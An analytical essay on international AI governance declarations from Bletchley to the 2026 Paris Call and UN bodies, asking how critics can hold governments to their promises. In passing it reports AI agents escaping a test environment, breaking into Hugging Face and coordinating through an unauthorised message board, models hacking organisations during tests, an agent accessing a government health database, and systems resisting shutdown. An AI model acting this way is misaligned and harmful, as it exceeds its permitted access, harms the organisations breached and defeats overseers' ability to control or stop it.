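At Bletchley, governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, but they left it to themselves to decide what was appropriate. A government that had since passed no law, tested no model and set no standard could therefore deny breaking its word. It could say that its officials had attended every summit, read the scientific reports and concluded that action was not yet appropriate. Critics could call that conclusion foolish, but they could not call it a breach. A government that had passed a safety law and then repealed it could use the same defence.

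At Seoul, ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and to define the capabilities that could cause it, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, less than nine months later. A critic can therefore ask whether the ministers had any proposals by then, and whether these dealt with thresholds, without having to judge what was appropriate. If they had no proposals, they missed their own deadline.

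The ministers would still have excuses. Since they had stated an ambition, they could say that they had tried. Twenty-seven governments and the European Union shared the task, so each could claim to have been waiting for the others. Companies had also promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds, and a minister might present those as the result. But he would have to explain himself in terms of the promise, whereas under the Bletchley wording he can end the conversation at once. Having to answer in those terms is one of the conditions for entrapment. If the ministers had named one government to collect the proposals, a critic would also have known whom to ask.

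The whistleblower promise in the 2026 Paris Call has a different weakness, which is that the leaders set no date for keeping it. If the Canadian government cannot tell an employee of an AI company in Toronto which office will hear her in confidence and which law protects her job, it has not yet done what its prime minister committed to. That is clearly its own responsibility, not another signatory's, but without a date it can keep answering that the channel is coming.

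### When one text cites another

The leaders at Seoul wrote that they were building on the work of the Bletchley summit, and they welcomed resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly had adopted two months earlier. The signatories in Paris in 2025 commended both previous summits, but governments in New Delhi named no earlier summit. UN members reaffirmed resolution 78/265 in resolution 78/311. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they agreed to create the AI scientific panel and the global dialogue, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains. They recalled the Compact when they settled the details in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

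A citation shows that the drafters knew the earlier text and that nobody objected strongly enough to have the citation removed. It does not show that the earlier text changed what any government wanted, or that the new signatories accept everything in it. China endorsed the 2025 Paris Statement and so joined in commending the Seoul summit, although it had not signed the ministers' statement there. It would be far-fetched to claim that China accepted the plan for thresholds by endorsing the Paris Statement.

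The 2026 Paris Call acknowledges the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul but not the governments' own Ministerial Statement from the same summit, although five of the Call's nine government signatories (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) had signed it. The omission may be revealing, but it may also have an innocent explanation, since companies were signing the Paris Call too and it was natural to mention what they had already accepted.

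Some of the Seoul ministers' ideas did return in 2026 without a citation. The ministers had warned about models that circumvent safeguards, and the Call for Control opens with cases of this. They had also planned to identify thresholds, and the leaders behind the Call wanted an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", which would require someone to have set the thresholds first. But researchers and companies had used this vocabulary for years, so the leaders could easily have taken it from them.

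The institutions provide better evidence of continuity. At Seoul, ten governments and the European Union declared a shared ambition to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. They had a network of safety institutes running by the end of that year, and the signatories of the 2026 Paris Call mention it under its newer name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The governments followed through on their stated ambition, but this does not show that the declaration bound them, since CSIS notes that Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada had already founded or announced institutes and might have connected them anyway.

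### What critics can quote to whom

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and blocked none of the three United Nations resolutions. Of the texts discussed here, critics can use only these against both governments. On the risks of frontier models, they can rely mainly on Bletchley, which is qualified by the phrase "as appropriate", because governments left safety out of the New Delhi declaration and focused the resolutions on human rights and development.

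A critic in Washington can cite more statements, but most of them are old. American ministers signed the statement on severe risks in May 2024, under a different president. In March of that year, the American representative told the General Assembly that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to UN Press' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The present administration can easily disown these statements. It has itself endorsed only one summit declaration, the one from New Delhi.

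Governments can also quote the resolutions at one another, on trade as well as safety. In both 2024 resolutions, the Assembly supported a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. When the Assembly adopted the second one, China's ambassador was attacking a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI, ABC News reported. Beijing could cite the phrase in support of that complaint, and it may have more use for the resolutions in disputes over trade and technology than safety campaigners have in disputes over dangerous models.

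Critics of the British government can cite its promises on whistleblowers and on publishing evaluations, as well as everything it endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada is the only country that endorsed all seven declarations, so its critics can cite more of their government's own statements than critics in any other country. Canada accepted a role in managing the risks of models developed on its territory, joined the plan for thresholds, called for mandatory testing and committed to protect whistleblowers.

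## Why governments signed, and why some refused

Officials' explanations help show why a government signed or refused to sign, but almost any government can find a respectable reason for either choice. An explanation is more credible when the government's spending and other policies are consistent with it.

### Britain, the United States and China in 2023

In 2018 a House of Lords committee warned that Britain could become a "passive observer" of AI and suggested holding a global summit on its ethical use. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace how the idea returned under Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister in October 2022 and hoped technology would revive a weak economy. In March 2023 his government promised to make Britain an "AI superpower" and said it was too early to regulate large models such as the one behind ChatGPT. In May the heads of Google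 DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed the existential risk from AI with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one in June, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

Sunak was more interested in hosting a discussion of rules than in writing any. Shortly before the summit he said that AI companies should not mark their own homework, but added that Britain would not rush to regulate. His government did, however, spend money on safety that it did not need to spend for the publicity. It had announced £100 million for a team to build up national AI capabilities. That summer it shifted the team's focus to safety, and in November it made the team the AI Safety Institute, with far more money than its American and European counterparts.

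The Bletchley Declaration called for little that the Biden administration was not already doing. The administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from American AI companies, and in the week of the summit President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of models more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. When Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris said that America could build a global consensus on AI in a way no other country could. The administration wanted other governments to copy its policy, and the summit let it present that policy to them.

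China's attendance was less certain. Some Conservative politicians objected to the invitation, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. Two weeks earlier, the Chinese government had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative. In passages quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), the government supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution for AI and insisted that no country be left behind. At Bletchley, the Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui said that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI. China also had a practical reason to demand this, since the United States had been restricting its access to advanced chips for a year. By attending, China could press that demand and influence the rules early, and the declaration imposed nothing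 on its companies.

### What the later hosts wanted

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had promoted an international digital bill of rights and wanted his country to become one of the top three AI powers. An agenda limited to the dangers of AI would not have suited him, which helps explain why the Seoul programme added innovation and inclusivity to safety.

Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit of February 2025 to compete for investment. The day before the closing statement appeared, he told investors and technology companies to choose France and Europe over the United States and Britain, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. Katz reported in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (2025) that Macron worried Europe was falling behind the United States and China and advertised €109 billion of AI projects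 in France. He also wanted simpler rules. A statement in favour of open AI and against market concentration suited a government hoping to build up its own companies against larger American ones.

Narendra Modi, who co-chaired that summit, argued there that governing AI must include giving poorer countries access to it, because they lacked computing power, skilled people and data. His government organised the New Delhi summit a year later around much the same concern. Keeping the text voluntary and leaving out safety probably also helped India get both the United States and China to endorse it, which the previous host had failed to do.

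### The refusals at Seoul and Paris

The Chinese government signed neither of the main texts at Seoul in May 2024. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* calls the government's reasons "not entirely clear" and suggests that China may have seen the process as promoting a Western view of AI governance. The missing signature on the leaders' declaration is poor evidence of a refusal, because China did not join the video meeting that produced it. China did send a representative to the ministers' meeting the next day. The ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models developed in their own countries, a larger promise for China than for most of those present. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments, which Brookings interprets as a test that let Chinese regulators learn what such a promise involved without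 the government making one.

The British government gave several reasons for refusing to sign the 2025 Paris Statement. A spokesperson told CNBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's spokesman said Britain had been unable to agree to every part. According to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*, another representative said Britain would sign only what served its national interests. The article also notes that Britain did join the summit's agreements on cybersecurity and sustainable AI.

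Britain's later conduct gives the security explanation some support. Its prime minister took part in the November 2026 meeting that produced the Paris Call, which deals mainly with safety and security. It is unclear whether Britain signed, because the Dutch government's list of signatories includes it and the Canadian list does not. But the British government also had a reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then delayed them, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it feared losing investment, especially from American companies. The same fear may have made it reluctant to endorse a text that the Americans were refusing.

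The American government gave no clear reason at the time for not signing. In a speech that day, Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation and foreign governments that were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also warned against working with authoritarian states, and China was among the signatories. Neither objection had much to do with whether advanced models were dangerous. The new administration was defending American companies and would probably have disliked a statement about safety testing at least as much.

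### Who signed in the autumn of 2026

In a Facebook post on 22 September, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support for the Call for Control. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that Singapore wanted to use AI for its people's benefit, but that the risks crossed borders and safeguards therefore required international cooperation. This is a plausible reason for a small state to sign. Singapore cannot make a company in California test its models, so it has more to gain from common rules than from acting alone.

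Dependence on American companies gave some governments another reason to sign. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw them from every customer. The episode alarmed officials elsewhere, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, responded that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Three months later, he and the other leaders behind the Call for Control asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". An international institution could give countries that buy their AI from abroad some protection against being cut off, as well as against dangerous models.

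Britain and France did not sign in September, as the Hindustan Times noted. Both were pursuing their own plans. Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister in July, wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency to secure a global agreement and presented his country as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He would need American and Chinese consent, so he had some reason not to sign a text that neither country supported.

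The 2026 Paris Call looks partly like a substitute for an agreement that France could not get from the G7. France was trying to create a high-level group within the G7 to test advanced models and share information about incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings in September and October, but that the Americans would not join the other six members in a statement. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) repeats Politico Europe's report of her account. On 20 October France could publish only its own summary of the talks. Macron held the Paris meeting twenty days later and obtained promises on the same two subjects, evaluation and incident reports.

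### Why the United States and China stayed away

The American position was public before either text appeared. On 1 September a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). That position was plainly incompatible with an appeal for an international institution. Another official complained that the French proposal for the G7 involved a vague framework and unnecessary bureaucracy.

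The day after the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris meeting without signing, he described the bilateral dialogue with China that the administration preferred. He said the two governments would exchange methods for testing models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Much of this resembles what the signatories in Paris had just promised one another. The administration seems to have objected mainly to committees and common standards that other countries could use to influence American companies, and less to testing.

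The Chinese government's absence is harder to explain from the content of the texts. In 2023 it had supported UN talks on an institution to govern AI, and the leaders behind the Call for Control asked for something similar. It may have disliked the demand that independent evaluators get access to companies' models. By then it also had its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Membership soon grew from 29 countries to 37, according to The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. But Kazakhstan belongs to this Chinese-led organisation and also endorsed the Call for Control, so membership did not rule out support.

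### Are the signatures tactical concessions?

A government makes a tactical concession only when it faces an accusation it wants to escape. In 2023 it was hard to accuse anyone of violating a norm on frontier AI, because governments had barely accepted any. In 2019 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted principles that called for safe and accountable AI but did not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

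In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4 and urged politicians to create new regulators. In Britain the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones complained that the government's policy would amount to "toothless exhortation". These critics accused governments of doing too little, not of breaking an accepted rule. Sunak also announced the summit enthusiastically rather than reluctantly, after the heads of the companies that any new rules would cover had encouraged him to hold it. China fitted the spiral model even less, because the British hosts were trying to win its signature while critics in their own party wanted it kept out. For the United States, Biden's order was the larger step, and the declaration added almost nothing to it.

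The 2026 signatures fit the description of a tactical concession better. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several heads of AI companies called for slower development. CeSIA and two other organisations had also launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking governments to reach an international agreement on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026. Governments responded to the alarm with two texts that require little of them and prohibit nothing, and in November CeSIA complained about the lack of prohibitions. If the campaigners'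 deadline influenced governments, signing these texts would look like a tactical concession.

However, the pressure was greatest on governments that did not sign. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as isolated in opposing ground rules, and contrasted President Donald Trump's position with Xi Jinping's. Nobody had comparable reason to blame Iceland or Moldova for the break-ins. Several signatories were trying to pressure others.

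Among the leaders who joined the Paris meeting, Burnham comes closest to a reluctant participant, though the evidence is anonymous and contradictory. One official had the impression that he did not care about AI at all when he took office, according to Politico reporting relayed in Greek by Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. His allies deny this, saying that he was always interested and that ministers, intelligence officials, Carney, Macron and King Charles impressed the subject's importance on him. If so, he was persuaded by colleagues rather than pressured by critics. A cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry reportedly made the danger more real to him, but it came about two weeks after the Paris meeting and so cannot explain why he took part. Before he appeared in front of a parliamentary committee on 30 November, he asked the AI Security Institute to put its strongest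 concerns in a letter. The institute replied that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham had asked for this warning and read it to Parliament, which a government trying to quiet its critics would not usually do.

The American government's behaviour outside the declarations may be a better example of a tactical concession. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, yet he agreed with Xi on a system for reporting AI incidents. In early October Bessent was still criticising "alarmism", but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). These steps required little of a government that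 rejected most of what its critics wanted. But a direct channel could also prevent an accident from becoming a crisis between the two rivals, so it is difficult to separate the critics' influence from ordinary self-interest.

### Other explanations

The desire for status explains the hosts' motives better than their guests'. Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, and a person familiar with Burnham's plans told Politico that an agreement would be a huge victory for middle powers. Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary, said that before Burnham took over, the government had discussed making AI the focus of its G20 presidency, so the ambition has outlasted individual prime ministers. But a country that is one of sixty or ninety signatories gains very little prestige. It may sign mainly because signing is easy and not signing would attract questions.

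Governments also signed to influence the agenda. The history of the summits strongly supports this explanation, because hosts and participants kept adding subjects that mattered to them, such as investment for France and access for India and China. A government can also protect its freedom of action, even in a text about safety. After the Paris meeting, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

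Some officials were probably sincerely worried. Wasil and Durgin compiled statements by American and Chinese politicians, officials and scientists about weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control. They looked only for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection shows that the concern existed in both countries but not how common it was. Many of the Chinese statements came from professors, but in 2024 a Chinese standards committee told AI providers to be cautious with models able to deceive people or copy themselves. In the same document, it also required providers to suspend users who repeatedly entered "illegal, unhealthy" content. The Chinese government may therefore have been sincere about safety but counted political control as part of it.

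The most cynical explanation is that governments signed to avoid doing anything else. The best evidence for this is Britain under Sunak. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by demanding binding rules for companies and mocking Sunak as "inaction man". In February 2024 the government predicted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models, but it proposed none. The explanation fits poorly with the European Union, which was completing its AI Act when it endorsed Bletchley, and with the Biden administration, whose executive order was stricter than the declaration. Most of the smaller signatories did not need an excuse either, because they had no companies building the most capable models and nobody expected them to regulate any.

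A government can have several of these motives at once, and they affect how useful its signature will be to critics. A prime minister who signed for prestige cares what an audience thinks, so he has something to lose when critics quote his words to that audience. A government that signed to protect its freedom of action has usually prepared an answer to such criticism. Critics may not need to trap officials who sincerely agreed, but may still have to help them defeat colleagues who want to delay.

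### Promising to restrain someone else

In the original human rights cases, the government that made the promise was usually also the violator. A dictator who signed a convention against torture could begin to comply by ordering his own police to stop. Most of the AI declarations concern models that companies build, so a government that wants to comply has to pass laws and hire people who can inspect the models, and the companies may resist.

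In 1988, in a case about a disappeared student in Honduras, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for abuses by private persons if it fails to take reasonable care to prevent or punish them. Critics could similarly accuse a government of neglect when a company releases an untested AI model. But neglect is harder to prove than torture, because the government can say that it is still drafting a law or that the company deceived it.

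Most of the governments behind the Call for Control also have no leading AI company to restrain, because the companies with the most advanced models are mainly in the United States and China. Norway or Kenya can demand mandatory testing without upsetting a large domestic industry. In the spiral model, a government signs easily because it underestimates how much its promise will later constrain it, whereas these governments may correctly expect the constraints to fall on others.

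Governments that host AI companies cannot always command them. As technology secretary in the Labour government, Kyle said that the companies he dealt with spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and that ministers needed "a sense of humility" and had to approach them with the statecraft they used with other countries. The United States cannot easily claim the same weakness. Its order against Anthropic in June 2026 removed two leading models from the market. The order concerned national security and foreign users, not safety testing, but it showed that an American government can stop a company quickly when it wants to.

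Some of the companies also helped bring about the promises. Their leaders had urged Sunak to hold a summit in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call alongside governments. The signatories agree on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", according to the text published by the Élysée. Companies may want this because they fear the technology or because they prefer one set of rules to many. Either way, a government can tell a critic that the industry has already agreed, and the critic must then show that the companies' promises are inadequate before accusing the government. This answer would be less convincing for Google and Meta, which did not sign.

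A promise about military AI is closer to the human rights model, because armies belong to the state. On 20 November 2026 Bessent announced such a promise by the two governments that had joined neither of the autumn texts. *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes him as saying that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but in the same remarks he limited the promise to "major" military actions. A critic who wanted to hold either president to the promise would first have to find out which version they had agreed to.

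## The UN follow-up bodies as places to question governments

Soviet delegates at the Helsinki review meetings had to sit in the room while others named prisoners, which made the criticism harder to leave unanswered than a letter to a minister. The AI summits never reviewed earlier promises. The closest equivalents to the Helsinki meetings are two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both have started work, but the Assembly did not ask either to question governments.

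### How the two bodies work

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's terms of reference, the Secretary-General proposes all 40 after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The first 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

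Panel members summarise and analyse existing research. They publish one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and can add shorter thematic briefs. They cannot inspect laboratories or demand papers from ministries. But governments can question the panel, because its co-chairs may appear before the Assembly up to twice a year to hear member states' views. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026), for example, told the co-chairs in June that their plans for drafting the first report were "highly impressive", and then listed its own priorities for the Dialogue.

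The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. All member states may attend, and so may companies, academics and campaign groups that register. Speakers sign up in advance. The Assembly wanted participants to discuss cooperation and share "best practices and lessons learned" on seven subjects, from safe systems to open-source software, but a government with no good practice to share can talk about something else.

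The Assembly excluded military uses of AI from both bodies. It handles them through its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and where major powers have voted against whole texts. In late 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, and 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to arrange informal talks on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the United States and Russia opposed both texts, and that Britain and France opposed the first. The exclusion may also let governments avoid some questions about civilian AI. Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in Geneva that armies were already using the same models and chips, so an official might refuse to discuss a commercial model on the grounds that it also had a military role.

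### The American objection

The Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. At the same meeting, the American delegate demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Fear of standing alone therefore does not explain why the United States let the AI resolution pass.

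Six months later, in February 2026, the same administration demanded a recorded vote on the list of 40 experts. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US delegate as calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

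Critics could have used this opportunity to remind the United States that it had allowed the founding resolution to pass. The delegates of Uruguay and Mexico said they regretted the vote, but the UN's summary of the meeting does not record anyone raising that earlier consent. An American official could have replied that the United States objected only to the panel "as currently constituted", but that reply would have been weak because the American delegate had attacked the mandate of both bodies as well as the choice of experts.

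### The first Dialogue, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* later counted delegations from 163. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher totals of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people.

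Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities. In the opening session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. He made his most specific demands of companies, asking them to test any system that children can reach and to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems. He mainly asked governments to support a network to build AI skills in developing countries and a proposed global fund.

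The format did not encourage anyone to ask what a government had done about its earlier promises. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* scheduled heads of delegation to make statements about their national "perspectives, priorities, experiences and approaches". Moderators questioned officials in the thematic sessions. One asked Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, which existing frameworks could serve as a common foundation for AI governance, and gave him three minutes to answer. He described the OECD's principles and the Hiroshima process, a G7 code of conduct for developers that Japan had promoted. The question did not address whether Japan had produced the risk thresholds it helped promise at Seoul. A delegate may have raised such a promise in a speech, but the programme set aside no time for anyone to press for an answer.

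Participants complained in general terms about the gap between commitment and compliance. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, speakers observed that many African countries sign treaties and then fail to implement them at home. But a complaint about "many" countries lets each government assume that it refers to others.

The UN's own agencies had to report, unlike its member states. In an earlier resolution, the Assembly had asked a working group of UN bodies to map their programmes for building AI skills and present the results to the Dialogue. The working group told delegates that 66 UN bodies had 623 initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one body. Someone who attends in 2027 can ask whether the number of joint initiatives has risen. Nobody produced comparable figures on what governments had done.

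The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" listed in the co-chairs' summary. Participants agreed that AI has promise as well as wide-ranging effects, that countries are very unequal in computing power and skills, that human rights matter throughout the life of a system, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four names a country or an earlier declaration, or deals specifically with the safety of the most advanced models.

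### The panel's first findings

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They presented its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on the first morning in Geneva. The panel found that scientific understanding and government policy were falling behind the technology, and that nobody could guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw quoted a more specific finding: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. The panel added that evidence of such violations was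 accumulating, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

In September, as world leaders were gathering in New York for the new session of the General Assembly, the panel published a brief on agents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the brief described how OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the July break-in at Hugging Face.

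These publications give critics a record of harmful conduct from a source that governments cannot easily dismiss, since most UN members voted to appoint the experts. Human rights networks worked hard to obtain such records. But the brief concerned a company's software. To use it to accuse the American government, a critic would have to add what that government had promised about such models and what it had failed to do. The panel's members have little room to do this themselves, since their job is to summarise research without prescribing policy.

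### How the UN questions states on other subjects

The UN's Human Rights Council examines every member state about once every five years, in a procedure called the Universal Periodic Review. The state under review submits a report on its record. The UN human rights office prepares two more documents, one from UN sources and one from submissions by campaign groups and others. The state's delegation then spends three and a half hours answering questions and recommendations from any other government that wants to speak. Afterwards the state must say which recommendations it accepts, and at the next review other governments can ask what it did about them.

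Under this procedure, the Council judges states by the Universal Declaration and their own voluntary pledges as well as by treaties, so an AI text's non-binding status would not in principle rule it out. Campaigners could already submit evidence of the uses of AI that resolution 78/265 calls on states to stop. They would find it harder to present the lack of a safety test for a frontier model as a human rights question.

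The Universal Periodic Review also has weaknesses. Friendly governments use up the time with praise, and so many delegations joined China's review in January 2024 that each had about 45 seconds. States can accept vague recommendations and merely "note" the demanding ones. A government can also stay away, as Israel did in January 2013 before returning that October, and as the United States did in November 2025.

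The UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace are closer to the AI declarations because their rules are also voluntary. In 2015 experts from twenty governments agreed on eleven norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Since 2019 every member state has been able to join the talks. No state has to undergo an individual review, but governments can fill in a survey of how they apply the norms. Governments also use the talks to accuse one another. In 2022 Western governments condemned Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine, and Russian delegates answered them. In July 2025 the members agreed to make the talks permanent, with a review conference every five years.

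### What the AI bodies lack

A critic would need a record of what a government had promised and done before questioning it at the Dialogue. In the Universal Periodic Review, UN staff assemble much of that record for each country. The AI panel organises its work by scientific theme and the Dialogue's co-chairs organise theirs by topic, so someone outside the UN would have to compile the summit texts, resolutions and relevant laws for all 193 members.

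Governments also have no duty to report. The founding resolution requires a yearly report from the panel and a summary from the co-chairs, but it asks states only to take part and, if they can, to help pay. Without a report from a government, critics have to find out whether that government has tested any models, and officials can dispute the critics' findings.

The Assembly did not provide for a right of reply either. At the UN, this right lets a delegation answer an attack from another speaker. It helps critics as well as governments, because every reply is another public statement that critics can quote later. In a meeting where everyone reads a prepared statement, officials can avoid replying.

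Finally, no government has a fixed date on which it must return and explain itself. The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, but any government can attend and discuss a different subject. The Assembly will also review the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, and may decide then whether to continue the bodies' terms of reference.

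The missing report is probably the most serious of these gaps, because campaigners cannot force a ministry to state in writing what it has done. They can still compile a record without the UN's permission, as the Helsinki monitors did, and ask the same question every May.

### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can issue orders that bind states. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Council's presidency, convened its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security, and so part of the Council's work, because it gives more people access to expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

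The day before the Council met, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

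The Chinese representative, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), he said that the opposing position would help "some major powers" try to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. Chinese diplomats thus supported UN action on AI and used the subject to attack the United States. Either country could veto binding rules if the Council tried to adopt them, so the meeting mainly served to put both positions on record. Other governments can now quote Fu's call for restrictions if China refuses to accept any on its own companies.

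### A divided vote in November

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes all member states, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Its title refers to support for the panel and the Dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Countries voting in favour included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

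In the 13 paragraphs, the sponsors affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI, opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, asked for wider access for developing countries, and left out military uses. They also wrote that governments must respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. North Korea was willing to sponsor that sentence, so it evidently expected the commitment to have no consequences for it.

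Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that Western governments had objected most to the passages on sharing technology and helping development, and that they were using pretexts to delay decisions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* and other Russian outlets relied on his account and gave no opponent's explanation, so accepting his version of their motives would be unwise. He also claimed that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments, but 99 of the 178 delegations that took part voted no or abstained. The draft passed because UN committees decide by majority and do not count abstentions.

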